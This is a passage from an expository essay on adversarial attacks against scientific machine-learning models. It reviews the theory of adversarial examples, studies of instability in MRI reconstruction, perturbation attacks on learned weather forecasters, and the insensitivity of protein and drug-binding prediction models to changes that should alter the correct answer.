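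High dimension therefore allowed a model with most of its coefficients wrong to pass any feasible test, but it didn't make a correct model vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 coordinates, a classifier could ignore 62% of them and still misclassify only one in 100 trillion points. When they started the simpler network from a perfect solution, further ordinary training lowered its average loss but created adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

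### What the inevitability theorems assume

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images. They treat an image of $n$ pixels as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, with each pixel between 0 and 1, and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Take a random image from that class. With probability at least

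$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. $U$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. If $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is 99.97%, which is hard to escape.

But real images are far from evenly spread, and the guarantee weakens quickly as they become more concentrated. Suppose a class of 28-by-28 images uses only half of each pixel's range. Then $U$ is $2^{784}$, and the theorem gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 9.3. That is as large as shifting every pixel by a third of the range from black to white, which anyone would notice.

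Shafahi and his colleagues showed that adding pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and the limit on robustness stayed the same relative to the size of the image. Small colour photographs with about as many input numbers as the enlarged digits (3,072 against 3,136) were far easier to attack, because photographs vary in more ways. The researchers concluded that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data and on how changes to an image are measured.

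Many scientific measurements resemble the enlarged digits more than the photographs. A stellar spectrum may have thousands of pixels, but a few properties of the star determine most of it, and the instrument blurs neighbouring pixels together. This makes $U$ enormous, so the theorem guarantees very little. The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, including pure static, whereas a scientific model could return no answer when its input doesn't look like a real spectrum. An attacker could still cause the model to return no answer, but a missing measurement is usually less harmful than a false one.

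*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares theorems of this kind and notes that some cover even *perfect* classifiers. This doesn't refute premise 1, because Shafahi's theorem counts a nearby image as adversarial whenever the classifier labels it differently from the original, even if its true class has changed. If the classifier is perfect, the nearby image either belongs to the class the classifier assigns it or belongs to no class and so has no right label. In either case, the classifier's response doesn't conflict with the truth.

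Other theorists doubt that real data are close enough to a boundary for these arguments to work. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that the arguments rely on most points of a high-dimensional blob lying near its edge, so they fail if natural images lie near the centre. The 2026 comparison also cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class is sufficiently localized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats the sphere result as a geometric result that may not apply to real images.

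Gilmer and his co-authors constructed a region that contains 1% of handwritten digits but lies 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The number of dimensions can't explain why its errors were about five times closer than they had to be.

### Scarce data and small models

A model might also be vulnerable because it had too little training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that the networks needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than on ordinary inputs. In theory, the difference for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes in $d$ dimensions is a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). If we ignore constants,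 that means 100 times as much data for an input with 10,000 numbers.

A model can have the main dependence right and still be vulnerable, as the regression on spectra with one informative pixel was. It was less vulnerable when it was trained on more stars. Using a physical theory to set the irrelevant weights to zero would also reduce its vulnerability.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke related vulnerability to the size of the model in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measured sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters learns from $N$ examples, each with $d$ input numbers, and fits their labels more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

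$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}$$

For 100,000 spectra of 1,000 pixels, this gives 10 for a model with a million parameters and 1 for a model with 100 million. The proof includes a factor of 1/512, so its strict guarantee is much weaker. Still, the trend suggests that a model needs many more parameters to memorise noise smoothly.

Labels in science are nearly always noisy, so the law's first assumption is realistic. But the law applies only to models that have memorised some of the noise, as Nakkiran's large network did with wrong labels. A small regression can't do that, and a scientist can stop training a large network before it does. The law also assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any quantity that changes gradually with the input is almost the same for nearly all the data. Stellar spectra don't fit this assumption well, because temperature varies widely from star to star and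 changes the whole spectrum.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the earlier assumption of isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data in which each observation depends on the previous one, such as successive readings from one instrument. The law in the 2026 paper still requires noisy labels. A model that has memorised errors in its labels is wrong about its target to that extent. These results therefore describe models whose errors are small on ordinary inputs and large on adversarially chosen ones, rather than models that have the target exactly right and are still vulnerable.

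Training may also be at fault. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but that training a network of fixed design will produce one that is either inaccurate or unstable. Vulnerability of this kind does show that something is wrong with the trained model.

### Images from incomplete measurements

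Magnetic resonance imaging is a good test of what scientists should expect from a method, because learned and classical methods do the same job. An MRI scanner doesn't record a picture directly. It measures how strongly various wave patterns are present in the picture, and a computer reconstructs the picture from these measurements. This is an inverse problem, usually written

$$y = Ax + e$$

where $x$ is the unknown picture, $A$ describes what the scanner measures, $e$ is noise and $y$ is the result. Taking fewer measurements makes a scan faster, but many different pictures then fit the same data, and the computer has to choose among them.

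Total-variation minimization, a classical method, chooses the picture with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. The method works well for pictures made of flat patches with sharp edges. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what pictures usually look like.

Some of these problems are sensitive whatever method one uses. For example, a scanner might record the sum of a picture's two pixels and 0.01 times their difference. If the pixels are 6 and 4, it records 10 and 0.02. If an attacker adds 0.02 to the second number, the exact solution becomes 7 and 3. Each pixel has moved by 1, fifty times the size of the attack, even though the computation is correct. A method that ignored the second number and always returned two equal pixels would be stable against this attack, but it could never detect a difference between them.

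### Unstable networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography, which reconstructs a picture from X-ray measurements. They ran some or all of three tests on each network: searching for tiny changes to the picture or the measurements that would spoil the reconstruction, adding small but visible details such as playing-card symbols, and changing the number of measurements.

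Four of the networks were unstable to tiny changes. With the MRI network Deep MRI, an invisible change produced a false picture that a doctor would find hard to reject, and larger but still nearly invisible changes made the picture unrecognisable. With AUTOMAP, another MRI network, a heart symbol in the original faded as the attack grew stronger. Classical methods produced good pictures from the same altered data.

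The other tests had mixed results. A tomography network trained only on ellipses lost all the added details. Its output stayed the same when the picture changed, which is the opposite fault from excessive sensitivity. Deep MRI preserved details well, though its training data contained no letters or card symbols. When five networks were tested with extra measurements, only Deep MRI's pictures kept improving, while three networks' pictures got worse and one's levelled off.

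Antun and his colleagues wrote that harmful artefacts might turn out to be rare in medicine, and that they had tested too few networks to show that every design is unstable. A bigger limitation for premise 1 is that they computed each attack against the network and then ran the classical method on the same altered data. The comparison shows that a stable answer was available for those data, but not that the classical method would survive an attack designed for it. The cosmology experiment of Horowitz and Melchior had the same limitation.

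### Attacking both methods

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, corrected the imbalance by attacking total-variation minimization too. This was difficult because an attacker needs to know how each measurement affects the result, and the method calculates its result over many rounds. They wrote the rounds out as one long computation that a computer could differentiate. They also trained more than 25 networks, using over two years of GPU time.

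The knee scans came from a public collection and were reconstructed from measurements equal to about 17% of the number of pixels. The table gives the average error in 30 reconstructed pictures as a percentage of each picture's overall magnitude. The attack strength is the size of the change relative to the measurements. U-Net and Tiramisu are networks that clean up a rough reconstruction, while ItNet alternates between cleaning up the picture and checking it against the measurements.

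| Method | No attack | 1% attack | 2.5% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-variation minimization | 8.4% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| U-Net | 8.2% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| Tiramisu | 8.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| ItNet | 7.1% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

The networks had smaller errors than the classical method, and the attack increased their errors by less. Knee scans don't suit total variation perfectly, but the networks also withstood attacks on artificial signals that do, which were made entirely of flat steps. A 6% attack on these signals gave an average error of 17.2% for the classical method and 16.4% for ItNet. With a 0.1% attack, the classical method did slightly better.

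Attacks damaged both kinds of method much more than random noise did. On artificial pictures of ellipses, random noise of 8% gave the classical method an error of 5.5%, and an attack of the same size gave 20.7%. The figures for ItNet were 2.5% and 19.0%. Genzel and colleagues call the two gaps comparable, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio of attack error to noise error is about twice as large for ItNet, so someone who had tested only with random noise would be more surprised by an attack on ItNet than by one on the classical method.

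They also gave the classical method the measurements altered to fool ItNet, and it produced the same false ellipses. The attack had put evidence of ellipses into the data, and both methods responded to it. This is the best support so far for the defence that a surprising answer can be a reasonable reading of altered data. However, attacks designed for the classical method did not work on the networks.

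The measurement pattern also mattered. When the researchers switched from radial lines to the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge, an attack produced line-shaped artefacts with both kinds of method, even though the new pattern included more measurements. The new pattern recorded some features of the picture only faintly, like the difference between the two pixels above, and no reconstruction method can fully make up for that.

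### Why the two studies disagree

Genzel and his colleagues suggested that training on noiseless measurements may have made the earlier networks unstable. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a version of ItNet trained this way failed abruptly at an attack strength of about 15%, while a version trained with random noise did not. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and his colleagues report that AUTOMAP's training data included added noise. The two studies also differed in their networks, data and attack methods, and Genzel's group did not claim that every learned method is stable.

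Matthew Colbrook, Antun and Anders Hansen took a more theoretical approach, asking when a computer can find a stable and accurate network. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) summarises this line of work as showing that this is possible under some conditions and impossible under others. Such a network may exist even when no training procedure can reliably find it.

Whether such a model is vulnerable seems to depend partly on how much accuracy users demand. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) treats the theory as evidence that deep learning can't stably compute highly accurate solutions even to some linear problems. It then proves that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is large. Genzel's results fit this pattern, since training with noise makes a network less likely to extract detail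 that the measurements don't reliably contain.

Even when reconstruction is stable, a network that classifies the reconstructed images can still be vulnerable. Genzel's group gave reconstructed digits to a classifier and found that small attacks on the measurements made it misidentify digits that a person could still read. This happened with every reconstruction method they tried, including total variation. A hospital that used a reliable reconstruction method with automatic diagnosis would have the same problem.

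### A fairer version of premise 1

A better version of premise 1 is that a model that represents its target responds to a change as the target would, as accurately as the available measurements allow. This doesn't require perfect stability, which the two-pixel scanner would lack even with an exact solution. If the target is very sensitive, as the atmosphere is, the model should be sensitive too. In an inverse problem, the model should follow what the altered measurements imply about the picture, even if that means a large change.

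Scientists also need to compare the model with the best alternative method under equally strong attacks. If the network and the classical method both show a blood vessel that isn't there, both are wrong about the patient. But anyone who rejects the network for this reason must also reject the classical method, and few scientists would accept that. On Genzel's evidence, vulnerability is no more a reason to distrust learned reconstruction than to distrust classical methods.

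Hogg could reply that equal errors under attack do not make two methods equally trustworthy. Users of a classical method can often analyse its errors in advance. If a picture consists of flat patches and the measurements meet certain conditions, the error of total-variation minimization is provably at most a constant times the size of the noise, for every possible perturbation. Genzel's networks have no such guarantee. Their good results come from a search for the worst attack, and the search may have missed it.

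The guarantee is less complete in practice than in theory. Total variation had an error of 8.4% on the knee scans with no added noise, which the simple form of the theorem rules out, so real knees don't meet its conditions exactly. But users know which assumption has failed and what the failure looks like. The method blurs fine detail and makes the picture look like an oil painting, more so as the attack grows. The networks' pictures stayed sharp, but under strong attack they contained small vessel-like structures in the fat around the knee, and radiologists have no general rule for telling such structures from real ones.

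## Weather forecasting, where small changes should matter

A scanner should usually give nearly the same picture after a small change to its measurements, but a weather model should not give nearly the same forecast after every small change to its input, because the atmosphere magnifies small differences. A model that represents the atmosphere has to be unstable in the same way the atmosphere is, which makes weather the hardest case for premise 1.

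### How errors grow

A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a global grid. A physics-based model calculates how these values will change by solving equations for the motion of air and heat. A learned model predicts the changes with a function fitted to past weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with a physics-based model. The starting estimate always contains errors, which grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

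In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early global model doubled about every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025) recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks for useful forecasts. But if errors always doubled every five days, there would be no fixed limit. Each time better instruments let meteorologists cut the starting error to a tenth, useful forecasts would extend another 16.6 days.

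Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow faster than large ones, which is the butterfly effect in the strict sense and makes the limit on forecasting much firmer. Suppose that an error in eddies 500 kilometres across takes two days to spoil the forecast of eddies twice that size, and that each halving of the size shortens this time by 37%, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Errors that start at 125 kilometres then reach 1,000 kilometres after about 4.1 days. If better instruments confine the initial errors to eddies of one kilometre, the forecast lasts 5.35 days, and no further improvement can extend it past about 5.4 days.

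Errors also grow faster in some directions than in others. If a change $\delta$ to the initial state is small enough, a physics-based forecast changes by approximately $L\delta$, where $L$ is a matrix that meteorologists derive from the model's equations. The fastest-growing perturbation is the one that maximises

$$\frac{\|L\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

where the double bars stand for overall size. Forecasters find it by taking an arbitrary perturbation and repeatedly applying $L$ and then its transpose, known as the adjoint. Each round stretches the fastest-growing part the most, until little else is left. ECMWF has used such perturbations since the 1990s to start its ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. With the adjoint alone, forecasters can calculate how one forecast quantity, such as the pressure at the centre of a storm, depends on every number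 in the initial state.

Backpropagation gives the same kind of gradient for a learned model as an adjoint gives for a physics-based one, so an attacker and a forecaster make much the same calculation. In the 1990s, meteorologists used adjoints of physics-based models to find the initial change that would most reduce the error of a 48-hour forecast, in effect an attack meant to improve the forecast. The forecasts improved, but as Vonich and Hakim (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, later work showed that the changes could not be assumed to correct real errors. Different measures of error led to very different changes, and many of the changes made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

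A large change in a forecast after a small, computed change to its input is therefore a failure only if the atmosphere would not respond the same way.

### Fabricated hurricanes and heat waves

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model that refines random noise step by step into a possible future state of the atmosphere. To change the forecast for a chosen city two days later, they altered the two recent atmospheric states that GenCast takes as input. The changes to each variable had to average zero over the globe. They could add noise of at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error in the short-range forecast that meteorologists combine with new observations.

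The researchers attacked forecasts for 100 population centres at random times in 2022. At full strength, the attack raised the predicted wind by an average of 30.7 metres per second over 12 hours, comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. It raised the predicted temperature by an average of 24.6 degrees and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. A third of that strength was enough, on average, to make the predicted wind or temperature count as extreme. The attack could also hide real events. The altered forecast for the European heat wave of 2006 showed 5 to 10 degrees Celsius around the North Sea, and the altered track for Hurricane Katrina no longer reached New Orleans.

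Imgrund and colleagues did not run the altered states through a physics-based model. The tiny percentages don't rule out such a strong response in a real atmosphere. (The abstract describes a change to less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the perturbation covers the whole globe and the percentage is an amount of noise.) The two input states contain over 10 million numbers. If each moves by 0.25% of its typical error, the whole change has a length of $0.0025 \times \sqrt{10^7}$, or about 8, which is as long as moving a single number by eight times its typical error. The good record of two-day forecasts doesn't rule out such a response either, because ordinary errors almost never combine in a way that produces a hurricane.

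Still, it is hard to believe that an undetectable change could turn a heat wave into 5-degree weather in two and a half days, and even the attackers call the result unnaturally mild. But rejecting the forecast because it seems implausible would mean returning to the "yikes" standard that Hogg wanted to replace.

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to make models forecast weather of the attacker's choosing in particular places, such as heavy rain over a farming region, while changing the forecast elsewhere as little as possible. They attacked CLCRN, which they had trained on daily rainfall or temperature in North America, and a version of Nvidia's FourCastNet, which they had adapted to predict one variable from its own recent history. Their method separates the input into coarse and fine patterns in space and time, penalizes changes to the coarse ones more heavily, and limits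 how much any single value can change. In the altered inputs, neighbouring places and successive days resemble each other about as much as they did in the originals. But in a test on ten American cities, the version that most strongly favoured changes to fine patterns matched the attacker's chosen forecast less well.

The experiments used only these two learned models. A physics-based model could not have taken the same input, because a series of temperature maps does not specify winds and pressures. Depending on those, the real atmosphere could develop in many different ways. The attack shows that someone can steer a statistical extrapolation of temperature, but there is no definite physical outcome to compare with that extrapolation.

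In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked the full FourCastNet, which predicts 20 variables. They tried to make its forecast for 24 hours ahead resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. When they changed only the air temperature two metres above the ground, the forecast moved close to that target. Changing this temperature only over part of South America altered the forecast there but did not make it match the target.

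Deng and colleagues describe both perturbations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well, at 0.565 and 0.105 times the noise's total size. But the noise covers all 20 variables, at 0.3 standard deviations each. If the ratios follow the formula in the paper, a perturbation confined to one variable has to average $0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20}$, or about 0.76 standard deviations, at every point. The standard deviation of surface temperature around the globe is about 21 degrees in the data they used, so the typical change would be about 16 degrees. The same calculation gives about 12 degrees for the South American version, and changes this large ought to alter a forecast.

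Arif and colleagues report no physics-based run either, and one would also have been awkward to arrange. Many physics-based models calculate the air temperature at a height of two metres from conditions at the ground and in the lowest layer of air, rather than taking it as a starting value. The GenCast attack is the best suited of the three to a physical comparison because it alters a nearly complete state of the atmosphere. The attack changed GenCast's forecast, but until someone makes that comparison, it remains unknown how much the same alteration would have changed the weather.

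### Gradients compared

Baño-Medina, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied forecasts of Xynthia, a storm that struck western Europe in February 2010. They used backpropagation to calculate how a learned model's forecast depended on the initial state, and compared these sensitivities with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model. The large-scale patterns were similar, which is good evidence that the learned model had picked up some of the physics of storms. The adjoint provides the independent expected gradient that Hogg's definition of an attack requires.

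Similar gradients don't rule out a successful attack, however. Suppose the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9. To a first approximation, an attacker can then choose a perturbation that leaves the physics-based forecast unchanged but moves the learned one by $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 44%, of the maximum possible for a perturbation of that size. A sensitivity map can look right to a meteorologist even when such an attack is possible. Results from one storm also don't show how well the gradients agree in other weather.

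A check that takes less computation is to try the perturbation on a second learned model. Vonich and Hakim used the gradients of GraphCast, another Google model, to adjust the initial state so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the average ten-day error by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in ERA5, any good model should have benefited about equally. But when they ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted states, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day. Much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own errors, so gradient descent had found changes that worked for the wrong reason, much as the adjoint searches of the 1990s had.

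In their 2026 paper, Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather as a check on GraphCast. They accepted a change to the initial state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted some of GraphCast's parameters instead. The gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, so a second model can filter out many changes that exploit the quirks of the first. But both models learned from ERA5, so they could share a mistake that this check would miss.

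### Missing butterflies

Tobias Selz and George Craig tested for the opposite fault in 2023. They started Pangu-Weather from slightly different states, gradually shrank the differences, and measured how fast the forecasts drifted apart. In a physics-based model the smallest differences grow fastest, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 follow-up found the same deficiency in models of very different designs, including GenCast.

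Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this with learned models of their own. In two physics-based models, ICON and PlaSim, the smallest initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, initial differences of every size grew at the same exponential rate. The learned models are therefore chaotic, but they lack the faster growth at small scales that sets Lorenz's limit. When the initial differences were large, both kinds of model behaved alike.

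They propose that this happens because the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a simple simulated system of 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, using networks of identical design. Small errors grew rapidly, much like the butterfly effect, in networks trained on every variable at every time step, but not in networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Yet the second group predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately, presumably because it had learned the fast variables' average influence without their tendency to magnify errors.

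Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small initial differences grow rapidly, and the growth depends on their size, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the simulated one because the one-hour version needs 24 steps to cover a day instead of one, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate. Its forecasts also eventually differ more at the finest scales than real weather could. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its growth is the real butterfly effect.

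These results count against the expectation that a more faithful model will predict better. A forecaster has good reason to choose the 24-hour version even though it is wrong about how small errors grow, but someone studying how far ahead weather is predictable has good reason to avoid it. GraphCast's month-long skill, for example, does not refute Lorenz, because the version that Vonich and Hakim used has a grid too coarse to include the motions on which his argument depends. They restrict their conclusion to large-scale weather for that reason.

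Newer models are designed to generate ensembles, so they might do better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. At scales of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts, started with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's variance and did not catch up. The other three already had about as much variance at that scale as the physical ensemble, whose variance had stopped growing, so their results there don't show whether they would amplify a much smaller difference correctly.

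### Sensitive in the wrong directions

GenCast seems to respond too weakly to some small changes in its input and too strongly to others. Tiny random differences grow too slowly in its forecasts, while a small computed perturbation can make it forecast a hurricane. Both can happen because a model's sensitivity depends on the direction of the change.

Suppose that over two days the atmosphere multiplies one pattern of error, A, by 10 and shrinks another, B, to a tenth of its size, while a learned model multiplies A by 2 and B by 5.

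| Initial error of size 1 | In the atmosphere after two days | In the learned model after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 10 | 2 |
| Pattern B | 0.1 | 5 |

The learned model is the more stable of the two in the worst case, since it never magnifies an error more than fivefold. But it underestimates the growth of A by a factor of 5 and overestimates the growth of B by a factor of 50. An attacker would use B, and an ensemble that started from errors of type A would greatly understate the uncertainty. Making the model less sensitive in every direction would reduce the overestimate for B but worsen the underestimate for A. This is a reason to be wary of ordinary adversarial training as a remedy for weather models, since it trains a model to keep its answer the same after a perturbation, regardless of how the atmosphere would respond.

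Learned models also differ greatly from one another. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added random noise of one standard deviation to the inputs of five models. Aurora and SFNO tended to remove the noise and produce realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic weather, and the noise badly disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast. No real atmosphere looks like those inputs, so there may be no right response to compare with. But the disagreement shows that models that forecast well on ordinary inputs can respond to unusual ones in very different ways.

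### A test that could settle the matter

A decisive test would run the same perturbations through both kinds of model. Researchers would first find a perturbation that greatly changes the learned model's forecast, altering only variables that the physics-based model also takes as input. They would then run both models from the original and altered states, and repeat the process with the perturbation that grows fastest in the physics-based model. The first comparison could show that the learned model is too sensitive, and the second that it is not sensitive enough. Doing only one would make the test one-sided, like Horowitz and Melchior's cosmology experiment.

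The physics-based model has errors of its own, so the test needs a second one to show how much disagreement is normal. Let $\Delta_L$ be the change in the learned forecast, and $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_Q$ the changes in two physics-based forecasts. A suitable measure is

$$R = \frac{\|\Delta_L - \Delta_P\|}{\|\Delta_Q - \Delta_P\|}$$

If $R$ is near 1, the learned model differs from a physics-based model about as much as another physics-based model does, so the attack's effect is not specific to learned models. If $R$ is 10, premise 2 is well supported. Researchers would have to repeat the test with perturbations of several sizes, because the butterfly effect depends on size. They would also have to measure within the first few days, before the forecasts have drifted as far apart as they can.

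Altered states may not last long in a physics-based model. In the real atmosphere, winds and pressures are closely balanced, and a perturbation that upsets the balance may radiate away as waves within hours. If GenCast turned such a perturbation into a hurricane, that would be strong evidence that its response was unphysical.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a numerical model does not by itself make a learned model wrong. Both physics-based models might use the same crude approximation for clouds, and a learned model that had found a better one would get an undeservedly high $R$. Nobody can test this directly by restarting the atmosphere from an altered state, but meteorologists could check whether the disagreement is largest where the approximation matters most, as in tropical thunderstorms, and whether it persists in a physics-based model with a grid fine enough to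 simulate those storms directly.

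## Protein and drug-binding models that ignore changes that matter

Learned weather models let the smallest differences between two starting states grow too slowly. Models that predict how drugs bind to proteins can be insensitive even to large changes in their input. When researchers filled a protein's binding pocket with bulky material that should have pushed the bound molecule out, several leading models still placed the molecule there. The attack succeeded because the models' predictions stayed the same when the correct answer had changed.

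### The reverse of the usual attack

The panda attack exposed excessive sensitivity, because the model's answer $f(x)$ changed while the truth $h(x)$ did not. A model is excessively invariant if changing an input $x$ to some $x'$ changes the truth but leaves the model's answer the same, or nearly the same if the answer is a number.

Both faults conflict with premise 1, but they require different evidence. To show excessive sensitivity, an attacker usually makes a change so small that nobody doubts the correct answer is the same. To show excessive invariance, an attacker needs a change large enough to alter the correct answer, independent grounds for saying that it did, and some limit on the change. Without that limit, if a network mistakes one photograph of a wolf for a husky, an attacker could turn every picture of a husky into that photograph and would only be repeating the same mistake.

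Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the fault on photographs. They built a network that can also run backwards. It loses no information until the last step, when it uses 1,000 of its internal numbers as scores for 1,000 classes and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as standard ones on ordinary photographs, and a gradient attack exposed the same weakness in a standard network.

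Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a network to tell two concentric spheres apart, this time in 100 dimensions with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. Once a few features are enough to predict the label in the training data, the network can ignore everything else.

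Making a model less sensitive to small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Adversarial training rewards a model for giving the same answer to every input within some distance of a training example, which is right only if the correct answer is the same for all of them. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but sliding the 3 sideways can change more pixels than that and leave it a 3. A model that ignores any change of up to 25 pixels will call the 5 a "3", while a model that ignores only changes of up to 15 pixels may still get the shifted 3 wrong. No limit avoids both errors, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of whether the picture shows a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues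 prove that finding a measure of distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

The researchers tested this on a network with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, the network would keep the correct label under any edit that changed each pixel by at most 40% of the range from black to white. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and for 88% of them most human judges agreed on a new label. The network's label matched the judges' on only 12% of the 50. On automatically edited digits that had changed people's answers, an undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for the robust networks they tried. The designers' proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same, which was the wrong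 result for digits that people now read differently.

### Small changes to a protein sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid. AlphaFold2 and a similar model, RoseTTAFold, predict the shape from the sequence of residues and an alignment, which is a table of related sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, the residues there probably touch.

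The first attacks on these models looked for excessive sensitivity. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, searched for small changes to a sequence that would greatly change the structure RoseTTAFold predicted. They measured the size of a change with BLOSUM62, a standard table $B$ that scores how readily evolution exchanges one amino acid for another. The distance between a sequence $s$ and an altered sequence $s'$ is

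$$D(s,s') = \sum_i \big(B(s_i,s_i) - B(s_i,s'_i)\big)$$

so that exchanging two similar amino acids costs little, and exchanging two dissimilar ones costs more. They allowed a total of 20, which was enough to alter about five residues. To compare two structures, they laid one over the other and calculated the root-mean-square distance between corresponding points, in ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre).

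Small changes to ten natural proteins moved their predicted structures by between 0.119 and 34.162 Å, and by more than 5 Å in eight of the ten. Jha and colleagues did not measure the real structures of the altered proteins. They relied on a rule of thumb that two natural proteins sharing half their residues usually match to within about 1 Å. A few proteins do refold after a small change, but they are rare and unlikely to account for eight out of ten.

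Experimenters had already measured the structures of eight of the unaltered proteins, so Jha and colleagues could compare each prediction's sensitivity to the attack with its original error. The correlation was 0.917. The two stable predictions had original errors of 0.9 and 1.3 Å, and the six unstable ones had errors of 4.1 to 37.3 Å, so the attack had its large effects on proteins RoseTTAFold had already got wrong. Eight proteins are a small sample, but the pattern resembles the one in the neutrino experiment, where the event that was easy to reclassify behaved like the network's known mistakes. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) reports that changing five residues also greatly altered AlphaFold's predictions.

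By this test, a model that ignored the sequence and always returned the structure of the nearest known relative would look admirably robust.

### Changes that should abolish binding

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used chemistry to choose changes that should have a large and predictable effect, rather than searching for a damaging change. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 had placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured position without being given the location of the binding site, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

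The first target was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in the pocket hold it in place. Masters and colleagues identified the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced them all in three different ways:

- Removal turns each residue into glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the pocket loses nearly everything that gripped the ligand.
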